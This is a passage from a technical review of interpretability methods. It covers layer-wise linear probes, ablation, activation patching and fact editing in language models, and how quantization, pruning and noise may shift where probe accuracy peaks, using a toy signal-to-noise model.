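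The procedure left some readable information in most of the larger models, since only 4 of 16 reached chance accuracy before Jiang's limit of 256 directions. Information can also survive in a nonlinear form. Even if a model depends on certain directions at a layer, that layer may not have computed the information they encode.

A probe's weights also don't reliably show which features the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for truth into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many rarely active features. When features were chosen partly for how active they were, deleting them changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for the features closest to the probe's direction.

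### Ablation at every layer

Jiang also deleted the probe's direction, one layer at a time, in three pretrained models after fine-tuning them on the tasks. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation over four training runs. Losses are percentages of above-chance accuracy, so on the bracket task, where chance is 9.1%, a 30% loss would lower accuracy from 99% to about 72%. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer is 11 in Pythia-160M and 23 in the other two models.

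| Model and task | Layer where the probe peaks (accuracy) | Loss from ablation there | Layer where ablation costs most | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 11 (98.8%) | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M, brackets | 22 (98.8%) | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 23 (99.0%) | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 11 (97.4%) | 3.6 ± 6.4 | 11 | 3.6 ± 6.4 |
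| Pythia-160M, permutations | 11 (63.0%) | 1.7 ± 0.6 | 11 | 1.7 ± 0.6 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 23 (97.9%) | 0.02 ± 0.02 | No clear peak | – |
| Mamba-130M, permutations | 23 (78.7%) | 0.06 ± 0.03 | No clear peak | – |

In all three models, the layer where probe accuracy peaks on the bracket task differs from the layer where ablation reduces performance most. On the other tasks, the two layers are the same in Pythia-160M, so Jiang's conclusion that they differ in all three models holds only for brackets.

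The contrast on brackets is clearest in Mamba-130M, where ablation causes a 46.3% loss at layer 19 and almost none at layer 23. It is weaker in Pythia-160M, where the losses at layers 7 and 11 differ by less than the spread between training runs at layer 7, and the probe was already at or near its ceiling from layer 6. For near-ties, Jiang recommends treating the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum as the readable layer. In Pythia-160M, this rule gives a layer from 6 to 10, depending on the run, and that range includes layer 7. In Mamba-130M, it gives layers 20 to 23, so the gap from layer 19 could be as small as one layer.

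Each ablation test deleted only one direction, so the curve shows how much losing that direction harms the model. A layer can seem robust because it holds the information in many directions. Jiang didn't repeat the fuller deletion at every layer, so the experiment doesn't show at which depth the models need the information most.

If a probe reaches its maximum accuracy at every layer, its accuracy can't show where the model computes or uses the information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

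### Copying a hidden state between runs

Activation patching replaces a hidden state instead of deleting part of it:

1. Run the model on one input, such as a string with an odd number of ones, and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on a second input that has a different answer. At one layer and one token, overwrite the hidden state with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and measure how far the output has moved towards the first answer.

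With s for the score the model gives the first answer, the usual measure is:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{second}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means that the copied hidden state made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the first answer's score. (The saved state can also come from another model, such as the intact version of a damaged one.)

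In Mamba-130M, patching the hidden state at layer 22, the second-to-last layer, at the token where the model gives its answer gave a recovery of 0.98 on both parity and brackets. On parity, deleting the probe direction did not do clearly more damage than deleting a random direction at any layer. The hidden state as a whole nearly determined the answer, even though no single probe direction was indispensable.

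High recovery near the output is weak evidence of where the model computed the answer. Patching the answer token at the last layer always gives a recovery of 1, because only the output step remains. The experimenter has to locate the computation by looking for the operation at which recovery rises.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found such a rise in two-layer models that predict closing brackets. To choose the right one, the model has to find the last bracket still open. Patching had no effect just before the second layer's attention and gave full recovery just after it. When they blocked that layer's attention from the closing position to the matching open bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 when they blocked a random connection. Together these results are good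 evidence that the second layer's attention retrieves the matching open bracket.

Nesting depth was also readable in these models, but deleting its directions had almost no effect. By Jiang's argument, that alone doesn't show that the models don't use depth. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggest that these directions help determine where the second layer attends.

Low recovery is also ambiguous, because the model may use the information from other tokens. If Okamoto and Sarti changed only the token just before the model's next turn, as their description suggests, the earlier tokens still held information about the original partner's expertise. Attention after layer 8 could have copied that information forward and overridden the change.

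Their main measure also relies on a probe at the last layer, where expertise is barely readable. But a more direct check of the output supports them, because late changes replaced about one in three of the model's five most likely next tokens, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none.

Interventions can have less effect closer to the output. In Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes speech as input, *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) replaced emotion information that lay outside the directions the answer depends on most directly. The effect was near zero at layer 16, peaked at layer 20 and then weakened. Such information may need to pass through several more layers before it affects the answer.

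Different interventions can also give different results. In a test of grammatical knowledge, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that pushing hidden states along a probe's direction never changed the model's behaviour, however strong the push, but patching whole hidden states at particular layers did.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Even a successful patching experiment may not identify the best layer to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, predicts correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original feed-forward outputs over a few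 neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns.

They also edited each fact at different layers with ROME, a method that changes the feed-forward weights in one layer so that the model gives a new answer. If the best layer to edit were the one where tracing locates the fact, edits should succeed more where the tracing effect is stronger. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

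This result is partly due to ROME's high success rate, which averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last and so left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and success varied more in those tests. Even there, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation.

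They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. In their view, tracing can correctly show which hidden states carry a fact without showing the best place to change it. The experiments used two models and short factual prompts, and didn't test probes. Still, they give good reason not to assume that the peak of a probe curve is the best place to edit or repair a model.

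### What a probe curve can establish

The layer where probe accuracy first rises is often more informative than the layer where it peaks. Suppose a last-token probe is at chance up to layer 6 and reaches 90% at layer 9, and the usual controls rule out surface cues. The experimenter can then conclude, without intervening on the model, that it must have brought the information to that token in linearly readable form by layer 9.

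Layer 9 is only an upper bound on the depth of the computation, because the model may have computed the information earlier at another token or held it in a nonlinear form. In Saurez and colleagues' division experiment, the model used information that a linear probe mostly missed, so Elazar and colleagues' claim that a model can't use information that a probe reads only at chance is too strong for linear probes.

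Probes also help researchers choose where to intervene. *From Behavior to Mechanism* probed the layers of Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether the model would ask a clarifying question instead of answering, which the paper calls a derail, and then ran two intervention tests. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that hadn't written the responses reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, so the wording of the prompts explained part of the larger model's peak of 0.87.

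The first test shifted the model's hidden states along a direction taken from layer 40, in the middle of the plateau. The direction was the average hidden state before derails minus the average before other responses, calculated from half of the 100 prompts. On the other half, the model derailed 40% of the time without a push, 86% with the strongest push towards derailing, and never with the strongest push the other way. Those two pushes were about as large as a typical hidden state at that layer, so these results show the effect of a large change.

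The second test deleted the same direction at all 80 layers, so that later layers couldn't write it back. The model derailed on 9 of 50 prompts, down from 21. When the two halves of the data swapped roles, derails fell from 23 to 5. Deleting a random direction instead left 19 derails in the first run and 23 after the swap.

These results are strong evidence that the model uses the direction. The remaining derails could come from related information in other directions, as in Jiang's experiments. Neither test identifies a particular layer, because the first intervened only at layer 40 and the second at every layer.

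## How could damage move the peak to the shallow layers?

Damage could move the peak to the shallow layers if the later layers stop separating the two classes, or if noise grows faster than the separation does. A toy model of a probe shows why noise that builds up steadily through the network may not be enough. The toy model is a hypothesis about damaged networks, and experiments on quantized, pruned or harmfully trained models can test it.

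### Separation and spread

Suppose positive and negative examples are equally common, and the hidden states of each class are normally distributed around the class average with standard deviation σ in every direction. The two averages are a distance Δ apart. Only the position along the line through the averages helps to tell the classes apart, because their distributions are identical in all perpendicular directions. The best flat boundary crosses that line halfway between the averages.

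On average, a positive example lies Δ/2 from the boundary. The probe gets it wrong if it strays from its class average by more than Δ/2 towards the other class, which is Δ/2σ standard deviations. The probability of this is Φ(−Δ/2σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Negative examples have the same error rate, so:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

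With Δ = 2 and σ = 1, accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%. Doubling both leaves accuracy unchanged because it depends only on their ratio. Under the same assumptions, AUROC is Φ(Δ/(√2σ)), or 0.92 here. The earlier shrinking-product example follows the same formula, with Δ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2 when the product was ±0.2.

Cai and Zhang (2018), in *High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis*, give the general version for classes whose spread differs between directions. It replaces Δ/σ with a signal-to-noise ratio:

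$$\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Here δ is the difference between the two class averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix both classes share. A difference of a given size separates the classes better in a direction with little spread.

A layer can raise accuracy by moving the class averages apart or by pulling each class closer to its own average. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) combines one operation of each kind in an image classifier. In *How deep is deep enough?* (2018), the early layers of networks trained on harder image datasets failed to improve class separation or even made it temporarily worse, so a flat start to an accuracy curve is not a sign of damage.

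Measuring Δ alone can mislead. *CLUE* (2025) compares how a language model's hidden states change during successful and failed attempts at a task, and reports that the distance between the two average changes grows with depth. That distance would also grow if all the vectors got longer, which would leave probe accuracy unchanged. The paper's plots are better evidence of separation because they show the classes overlapping in shallow layers and forming compact clusters in the final ones.

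### Three constructed curves

The table applies the formula to made-up values of Δ in a network with an embedding and five layers. The intact network has σ = 1 throughout. In both damaged cases, every layer adds independent noise with variance 1, so the total variance at layer l is 1 + l.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ in the intact network | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
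| Accuracy, intact | 69% | 76% | 84% | 92% | **93%** | 90% |
| Accuracy, case A: same Δ, added noise | 69% | 69% | 72% | **76%** | 75% | 70% |
| Accuracy, case B: Δ stuck at 1.0, same noise | **69%** | 64% | 61% | 60% | 59% | 58% |

At layer 3 in case A, for example, σ is √4 = 2, and Φ(2.8/4) is 76%. The variance grows steadily because of the residual stream. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) explains that each layer adds its own error to the error already in the stream. If the errors are independent, their variances add.

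In case A, the damaged layers keep the classes as far apart as before. Accuracy falls by up to 20 points, but the peak moves only from layer 4 to layer 3. Layer 3 leads by only about one point, a difference many probing experiments couldn't distinguish from chance.

In case B, the later layers add nothing to the separation, and accuracy peaks at layer 0. The peak exactly matches the intact network's score at that layer, so the damage hasn't improved the shallow layers. The probe uses cues that were already in the input, such as sentiment words, and every later layer makes them harder to detect. If a suspect model's shallow peak is clearly higher than the reference model's score at the same layer, case B can't explain it.

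### What an inverted peak requires

The peak is at layer 0 when Δ/σ is lower at every later layer than at layer 0. Noise alone can cause this only if σ grows by a larger factor than Δ. In the intact network, Δ at layer 3 is 2.8 times its initial value, so the variance there would have to rise almost eightfold. In case A it rises fourfold, which is not enough for noise alone to move the peak to layer 0.

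A failure to build the signal is also not quite enough to produce a shallow peak. If Δ stays at 1.0 and the layers add no noise, accuracy is 69% at every layer.

A small change in damage can move the peak by several layers. Suppose the noise is as in case A, but the layers build only half of the extra separation. Accuracy is then 69, 66, 67, 68, 67 and 64%, with the peak at layer 0 by less than a point. If the layers build 60% of the extra separation, the curve hardly changes, but the peak jumps to layer 3 without passing through layers 1 and 2. How far the peak has moved is therefore a poor measure of how badly a model is damaged.

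An inverted peak also requires information in the shallow layers that the probe can use. In Marín's experiment on right and wrong answers, accuracy started at chance in all six models, which corresponds to Δ = 0 at layer 0. If damage stopped the later layers from increasing Δ, accuracy would be 50% at every depth and there would be no peak. Last-token probes often start at chance too, so an inverted peak in their accuracy would probably appear a few layers in.

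### How fast does the noise grow?

Noise could invert the curve without any loss of Δ if later layers amplified it. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, describe the growth of error in quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits, with a simple recurrence:

$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l$$

R is the size of the accumulated error relative to the intact model's hidden states, both measured as sums of squares. Q is the new error a layer introduces, and G is the factor by which the layer multiplies the error it receives, so that error grows when G is above 1.

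Applying the same rule to the noise variance in the toy network, with G = 3 and Q = 1, gives variances of 0, 1, 4, 13, 40 and 121. Even with the intact network's Δ, accuracy is then 69, 69, 67, 65, 59 and 55%, and it peaks at layer 0 by a fraction of a point. Each step of the toy network stands for about six layers of a 32-layer model, so a factor of 3 per step corresponds to multiplying the variance by only about 1.2 per layer.

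Zhou and colleagues measured G in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and weights rounded to 3 bits. The smaller models amplified error throughout their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly preserved it or reduced it slightly. If the toy model is right, small models should be more prone to inverted peaks at the same precision. But the measurements cover error in all directions, and only error that a probe can't separate from the feature affects the probe.

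*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives a worst case in which errors compound from layer to layer. If each layer lengthens the error vector it receives by at most 10%, an error from the first of 32 layers could be up to 19 times as long by the last. Real networks can stay far below this limit.

Pretrained models can even cancel some of their own error. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format and compared its hidden states with those of the original model. Each layer's new error tended to point against the error from earlier layers. Over the first 48 of the 64 layers, this cancelled about half of the squared error that the layers would otherwise have added. Almost no error cancelled in a version with random weights. Removing the opposing part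 of the error in layers 17 to 48 of the pretrained model nearly tripled the final relative error.

Mild quantization of a large pretrained model should therefore do less harm than case A. Almost all the cancellation came from the way layers respond to errors in their input. Heavier damage might disrupt that response. The noise would then grow faster while the layers also became worse at building the feature. Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

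### Damage at different depths

Cases A and B assume that every layer is damaged. The next table gives the predicted curve when the damage is more localized.

| Site of damage | Predicted curve | Constructed accuracies, layers 0–5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First layers destroyed | A fall straight after layer 0, then flat | 69, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Last layers only | The intact rise, then a sharp drop | 69, 76, 84, 92, 69, 67 |
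| Output matrix only | Unchanged | 69, 76, 84, 92, 93, 90 |

Destroying the first layers can produce an inverted peak even if the later layers are intact, because those never receive usable input. Probe accuracy drops to chance if the damaged layers write large noise into the residual stream, but if they write almost nothing, the embeddings survive and a probe that averages over all tokens could stay near its layer-0 score. An inverted peak therefore shows that the deep layers lack the feature, but the damage may be in much earlier layers.

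Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), the same group, provide some evidence for this in a companion study, *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on facts that both the original and a 4-bit version recalled correctly. Rounding only the first two layers to 2 bits lowered accuracy from 100% to 41.7%, and rounding the first six lowered it to 2.5%. The remaining layers stayed at full precision but couldn't repair the damage. These figures measure the model's answers, so a probe might still find some information in its hidden states.

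The same study kept the first layers at 8 or 4 bits and rounded the rest to 2. The hidden states stayed close to the original model's until they reached the 2-bit layers, where the similarity collapsed immediately. This fits the rise and drop predicted for late damage. In the constructed example, extra noise with a variance of 8 at layers 4 and 5 moves the peak from layer 4 to layer 3, a much smaller change than an inversion.

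Damage to a single middle layer may have little effect on a model's output. *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (2026) damaged a 40-layer model and trained a second model to infer the damaged layer from the first model's picture-naming errors. The second model identified the layer in 36.1% of cases for layers 0 to 2 and 19.5% for the last four, compared with 2.5% for guessing. For layers 3 to 18, it did little better than guessing. The paper attributes this to redundancy in the middle layers. Damage to any of these layers might also cause similar errors, which would make the layer hard to identify even if the damage were severe.

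The output matrix converts the final hidden state into scores for the next token. It acts after the last point on the probe curve, so damage to it can turn the model's answers into nonsense while the hidden states for a fixed prompt, and therefore the probe curve, stay the same. If the model uses the same matrix for its embeddings, however, the damage also affects the hidden states, starting at layer 0.

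Hidden states can also change while the output stays nearly the same. In Chen and colleagues' 4-bit model, the vector entering the output matrix had rotated by about 12.5 degrees on average, but average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

### Where real networks depart from the toy model

The toy model treats damage as random noise, but rounded weights produce the same error every time the language model processes the same text. If the error shifts all hidden states by the same amount, a probe trained on the damaged model moves its boundary to compensate. Only error that varies between examples of the same class adds to σ, and a probe can sometimes subtract even that error using other coordinates of the hidden state.

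Case A could also turn into case B in later layers. The noise that leaves layer 2 is part of the input to layer 3, and enough of it could stop layer 3 from building the feature. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* proposes a contrast similar to the one between cases A and B. In the 4-bit models, the attention and feed-forward parts worked much as before but less precisely, while in the 2-bit models the feed-forward outputs barely resembled the originals.

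That study also compared the main directions of the error with the main directions of the original hidden states. The overlap was about 0.8 at 2 bits and 0.3 at 4 bits, where 1 is complete overlap, and the paper concludes that 2-bit error directly interferes with the model's main features. But the high overlap fits a missing signal (case B) at least as well as it fits interference. The error is the damaged hidden state minus the original, so if the damaged state lacks a feature, the error contains that feature with its sign reversed.

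The researchers used the logit lens, not probes, to track the correct answer's probability through the layers. The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to intermediate hidden states. In the 2-bit models, the probability stayed near zero at every layer. The logit lens detects only information that is already in the form the output needs, so a trained probe could still find a shallow peak in these models.

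Assuming equal spread in all directions is another simplification. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) used probes on several model families to identify which of ten languages a word belonged to. Probes on the full hidden state were at least 96% accurate at every layer. In the middle layers of all the Qwen3 models and some others, a probe using only the directions with 98% of the variance had near-chance accuracy, while one using only the remaining directions was at least 99% accurate. This didn't happen in the OPT and XGLM families.

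Noise could easily disrupt a feature in such low-variance directions. Suppose two classes are 0.4 apart in a direction where σ is 0.1, which gives 98% accuracy. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers this to 81%. If the classes are instead 4 apart in a direction where σ is 1, accuracy also starts at 98%, but the same noise barely changes it. Damage could therefore invert one label's accuracy curve and leave another's nearly unchanged in the same model.

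Finally, the formula gives the accuracy of a probe built from the exact class averages and covariance, but real probes estimate their boundary from limited data. *On Two Simple and Effective Procedures for High Dimensional Classification* (2015) shows that the standard linear rule becomes less accurate as the number of coordinates approaches the number of training examples. Cai and Zhang point out that with far more coordinates than examples, the rule fails completely because the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Regularized probes avoid that failure but can still be less accurate than Φ(Δ/2σ), and the shortfall can differ between layers. A shift in the peak could therefore partly reflect how hard the damaged hidden states are to learn from, which an experimenter can check by training the probes on more examples.

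## What happens to the curve when weights are quantized, perturbed or pruned?

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. With b bits, a weight can take only 2ᵇ values: 256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits and 4 at 2 bits. The simplest method spaces these values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in a group and rounds each weight w to the nearest one:

$$s = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}, \qquad \hat{w} = w_{\min} + s \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w - w_{\min}}{s}\right)$$

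In a hypothetical group with weights from −0.3 to 0.3, the step s is 0.04 at 4 bits and 0.2 at 2 bits. A weight of 0.19 rounds to 0.18 at 4 bits and 0.10 at 2 bits.

Pruning sets weights to zero, usually the ones with the smallest absolute values. Engineers often fine-tune the remaining weights afterwards. Researchers also damage models on purpose by adding random noise to the weights or by zeroing part of a weight matrix, which they call a lesion.

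Only probes trained at many depths can show an inverted peak directly, but most experiments on quantized, perturbed or pruned models measured something else, such as the accuracy of their answers.

### Two ways in which quantization fails

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* studies how quantization damages language models. Zhou and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to complete statements such as "The capital of France is", covering 39 kinds of fact. They quantized the models with GPTQ, which uses sample texts to choose rounded weights that change each layer's output as little as possible.

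The original Llama 3.1 8B completed 7,777 statements correctly, and the 4-bit version got 2,116 (27%) of these wrong. The 4-bit versions of the other three models each failed on about 12% of the statements their originals had completed correctly. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero.

The wrong answers also differed between 4 and 2 bits. At 4 bits, the correct answer usually stayed among the model's five most likely tokens. At 2 bits, it ranked in the thousands, and the models produced common tokens such as "the" or a full stop instead. The damage extended beyond factual recall, with Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 63.4% to 61.4% at 4 bits, 49.1% at 3 bits and 24.2% at 2 bits, which is no better than guessing among four options.

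Zhou and colleagues call the 4-bit failure signal degradation. The model still computes in the same way, but accumulated errors make the result less precise. They call the 2-bit failure computation collapse, because the model's components stop working and the early layers destroy the information. They don't tie either failure to a fixed number of bits.

Measurements inside Llama's feed-forward layers support the distinction. Gates in these layers switch individual units on or off depending on the sign of their input. At 2 bits, more than 30% of the gate inputs had the wrong sign, and the most active 1% of units barely overlapped with those in the original model. At 4 bits, the feed-forward output still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the original output, even for facts the model got wrong, but at 2 bits the similarity was close to zero.

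Activation patching gave a similar result. Copying a hidden state from the original model into the 4-bit one, at the last token of the subject ("France") in an early layer, made the correct answer much more likely. The same change had no effect on the 2-bit model, because its later layers couldn't use the correct hidden state.

### The layer-wise curves

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to plot the probability of the correct answer at each layer. The 4-bit Llama's curve stayed close to the original model's for facts it retained. For facts it lost, the probability still rose in the middle-to-late layers, but less than in the original.

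They then tried to recover the lost facts. In Llama and Mistral they kept the first two layers at 8 bits, and in Qwen3 and Gemma 2 they kept certain extreme weights at high precision. Next, they found the layer where the model was most confident and amplified that layer's predictions. The table gives the percentage of lost facts that each model then got right.

| Model | 4-bit | With protected weights | With protection and amplification |
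|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 67.9 | 75.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 66.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 40.2 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 33.9 | 64.1 |

The first column contains zeros because the researchers picked exactly the facts that the 4-bit model got wrong. Almost any change to the rounding would recover some of them. Llama quantized with AWQ, another 4-bit method, got 28.2% of its lost facts right without any repair.

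The extra gain from amplification, between 7 and 40 percentage points, is more informative because it suggests that an intermediate layer often favoured the correct answer before later layers overrode it. For these facts, the 4-bit curve therefore falls near the end of the network, but it doesn't peak in the shallow layers. The amplification factor ranged from 2 to 9 across the models, and if the researchers chose this factor using the same facts on which they measured the gains, the gains are somewhat too high.

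On MMLU and a set of maths problems, the researchers compared the main directions of the quantized and original hidden states. In the 3-bit and 4-bit models, the similarity dropped at first, then recovered and levelled off in deeper layers. If the errors had only accumulated, the similarity would have kept falling. The recovery fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that pretrained layers cancel part of the error they receive.

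The flat logit-lens curve at 2 bits also appeared with AWQ. The next table gives fuller results from Zhou and colleagues' test of rounding only Llama's first layers to 2 bits. It shows the percentage of facts the model still got right.

| Layers rounded to 2 bits | Facts that the 4-bit model retained | Facts that the 4-bit model lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 65.5 | 15.0 |
| 0–1 | 41.7 | 5.3 |
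| 0–2 | 24.7 | 2.5 |
| 0–3 | 10.7 | 1.0 |
| 0–5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Damage to layer 0 alone (the first transformer layer, not the embedding) made the model lose about a third of the facts it had retained after 4-bit rounding throughout the network.

This looks like the case in which the toy model predicts that accuracy falls immediately after the embeddings. The prediction also fits a measurement of the fully 2-bit model, in which the attention and feed-forward outputs had lost nearly all similarity to the originals but the residual stream kept some of its structure. A probe that averages over all tokens could therefore peak at or near layer 0.

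This study didn't include such a probe. The table measures the model's answers, and a flat logit-lens curve doesn't rule out a shallow peak. The 2-bit Llama could therefore plausibly have an inverted peak, but the study didn't observe one.

### A curve that rises later

Jin and colleagues come closest to directly testing how damage changes the curve. They trained probes throughout the 18-layer Gemma 2B, with its weights stored at 32, 16 and 8 bits, to classify the sentiment of film reviews and detect sarcasm in headlines.

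The 16-bit and 32-bit curves were nearly the same. At 8 bits, accuracy rose more slowly with depth, so the model needed more layers to reach a given accuracy. This shifted the curve towards deeper layers, the opposite of what an inverted peak requires.

They also tested unusual input by putting either "aaa" or "bbb" in front of each text, chosen at random regardless of the label. Accuracy again rose more slowly. This result goes against the suggestion from image models that unfamiliar input might move a language model's peak to shallower layers. However, the prefix is a small change that leaves the words of the review intact.

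Jin and colleagues describe how quickly accuracy converges, not where it peaks, and convergence can shift to a later layer while the peak shifts to an earlier one. In the toy model's case A, where every layer adds noise but still builds the feature, accuracy first reaches 76% at layer 3 instead of layer 1, while the peak moves from layer 4 to layer 3. So a slower rise doesn't prove that the peak has moved deeper.

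The damage was also mild. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested simple 8-bit rounding on eight models, which answered about as accurately as they did at 16 bits. Since 8-bit rounding usually does so little harm, we can infer little about severe damage from the Gemma 2B result. Jin and colleagues also changed the precision of only one model and describe the shift without giving its size.

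### Quantized models that still peak in the middle

Probes on 4-bit models give more precise depths. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) probed three instruction-tuned models for whether an answer or claim in the prompt was true. It used 400 examples from each of three existing benchmarks and 400 from a synthetic set of simple facts. The probes read the last token at every layer, including the embedding. The table gives the layer where the linear probe had the highest AUROC, with the AUROC in brackets.

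| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Mistral 7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 13 (0.914) | 16 (0.904) | 19 (0.915) |
| HaluEval, answers about a supplied text | 15 (0.998) | 18 (0.998) | 19 (0.997) |
| FEVER, claims checked against Wikipedia | 17 (0.955) | 14 (0.960) | 20 (0.921) |
| Synthetic facts | 32 (1.000) | 18 (0.998) | 17 (1.000) |

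On the three existing benchmarks, the peaks were at relative depths of 0.41 to 0.56 in Llama and Mistral, and 0.68 to 0.71 in Qwen. Small neural networks used as probes gave similar scores, and their deepest peak on these benchmarks was at 0.89. On the synthetic facts, accuracy was nearly perfect across several late layers, so the peak at layer 32 in Llama is arbitrary.

The location of any single peak here is imprecise. Each test set had only 80 examples, and Aiersilan picked the best layer by its average test score over three training runs. He estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02. These uncertainties could move a peak by several layers within the plateau, but they are unlikely to move it from near layer 0 to the middle of the network.

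On HaluEval, too, a curve can peak in the middle even when a shallow cue is available. The spread of the last token's attention in the first layer was enough on its own to separate true from false answers, with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941, but the hidden-state probes still did better at intermediate depths.

Aiersilan didn't probe the same models at full precision, so the experiment doesn't show whether quantization moved the peak. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* placed the best layer for truth between 0.64 and 0.80 of depth in seven undamaged Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, and Aiersilan's 4-bit Qwen2.5 peaks fall within that range. The two studies used different datasets and procedures, so this comparison can rule out only a large shift.

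A peak in the normal range is also expected for these models, because a 4-bit model normally keeps most of its abilities, and both the toy model and the logit-lens curves suggest that moderate noise leaves the signal in the middle and late layers. Aiersilan's results are good evidence that a model can be quantized without an inverted peak, but they don't cover models whose abilities quantization has destroyed.

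### Damaging or restoring one layer at a time

An experimenter can try to locate damage by quantizing one layer, retraining the probes and measuring the drop in accuracy at the original peak. An informal experiment on BERT-base used this method with probes for parts of speech and phrases, whose accuracy peaked at layer 4, and for names, whose accuracy peaked at layer 5. Accuracy dropped when the quantized layer was at or just before the peak, but quantizing later layers had no effect.

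The second half of this result follows from the order of computation. A hidden state at layer 4 depends only on the embedding and the first four layers, so changing layer 9 cannot affect it. In the same experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, the probes for phrases, parts of speech and names peaked at layers 4, 8 and 11 of 36, and between 25 and 32 layers appeared to be harmless to quantize. Exactly 25 layers come after the deepest peak, and 32 come after the shallowest.

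The first half is more informative, because damage to layer 1 could have done as much harm as damage to layer 4. If the result holds more widely, it would suggest that the layers just before a peak contribute much to making the feature readable. But the experiment used one random seed and measured changes only at the old peak, so it doesn't show whether the peak moved.

Testing whether the later layers matter to the model itself requires measuring its output. Hu and Ramachandran rounded all the weights of nine models to 4 bits, restored one layer at a time to 8 bits, and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned on 22 tasks. They then restored layers together, starting with those that had helped most on their own. On average, restoring about 20% of the layers recovered half of the lost accuracy, 49% recovered three quarters and 73% recovered nine tenths.

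In every model except Qwen3-8B, the damage was spread widely, which supports the toy model's assumption that quantization harms many layers at once. In Qwen3-8B, restoring three layers recovered almost all of what was lost.

Hu and Ramachandran also tested whether a measurement that takes less compute could identify the layers worth restoring. Activation patching identified the first and last feed-forward blocks, but restoring the first and last layers recovered at most 13% of the lost accuracy in six of the nine models. Changes in attention head activity and simple weight statistics didn't predict the right layers either. They didn't try linear probes, so their result doesn't directly refute using probe peaks as a guide, but it is a reason to check any such guide by restoring the layers it picks.

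Where quantization does the most harm also depends on the test used. Zhou and colleagues quantized progressively more layers to 4 bits, starting from the first. Llama and Mistral lost the most accuracy when the first few layers were quantized, while Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 lost it evenly across the network. Hu and Ramachandran looked for the layer that was most useful to restore. In Llama it was the second, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues, but in Mistral it was the last. They also found that the damage in Qwen3-8B was concentrated rather than even.

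The two groups used different rounding methods and tasks. They also measured different effects. Quantizing one layer in an intact network shows how much harm that does alone, while restoring one layer in a quantized network shows how much that can help when the other layers are still quantized. Neither result shows where a probe curve would peak.

### Noise in the weights

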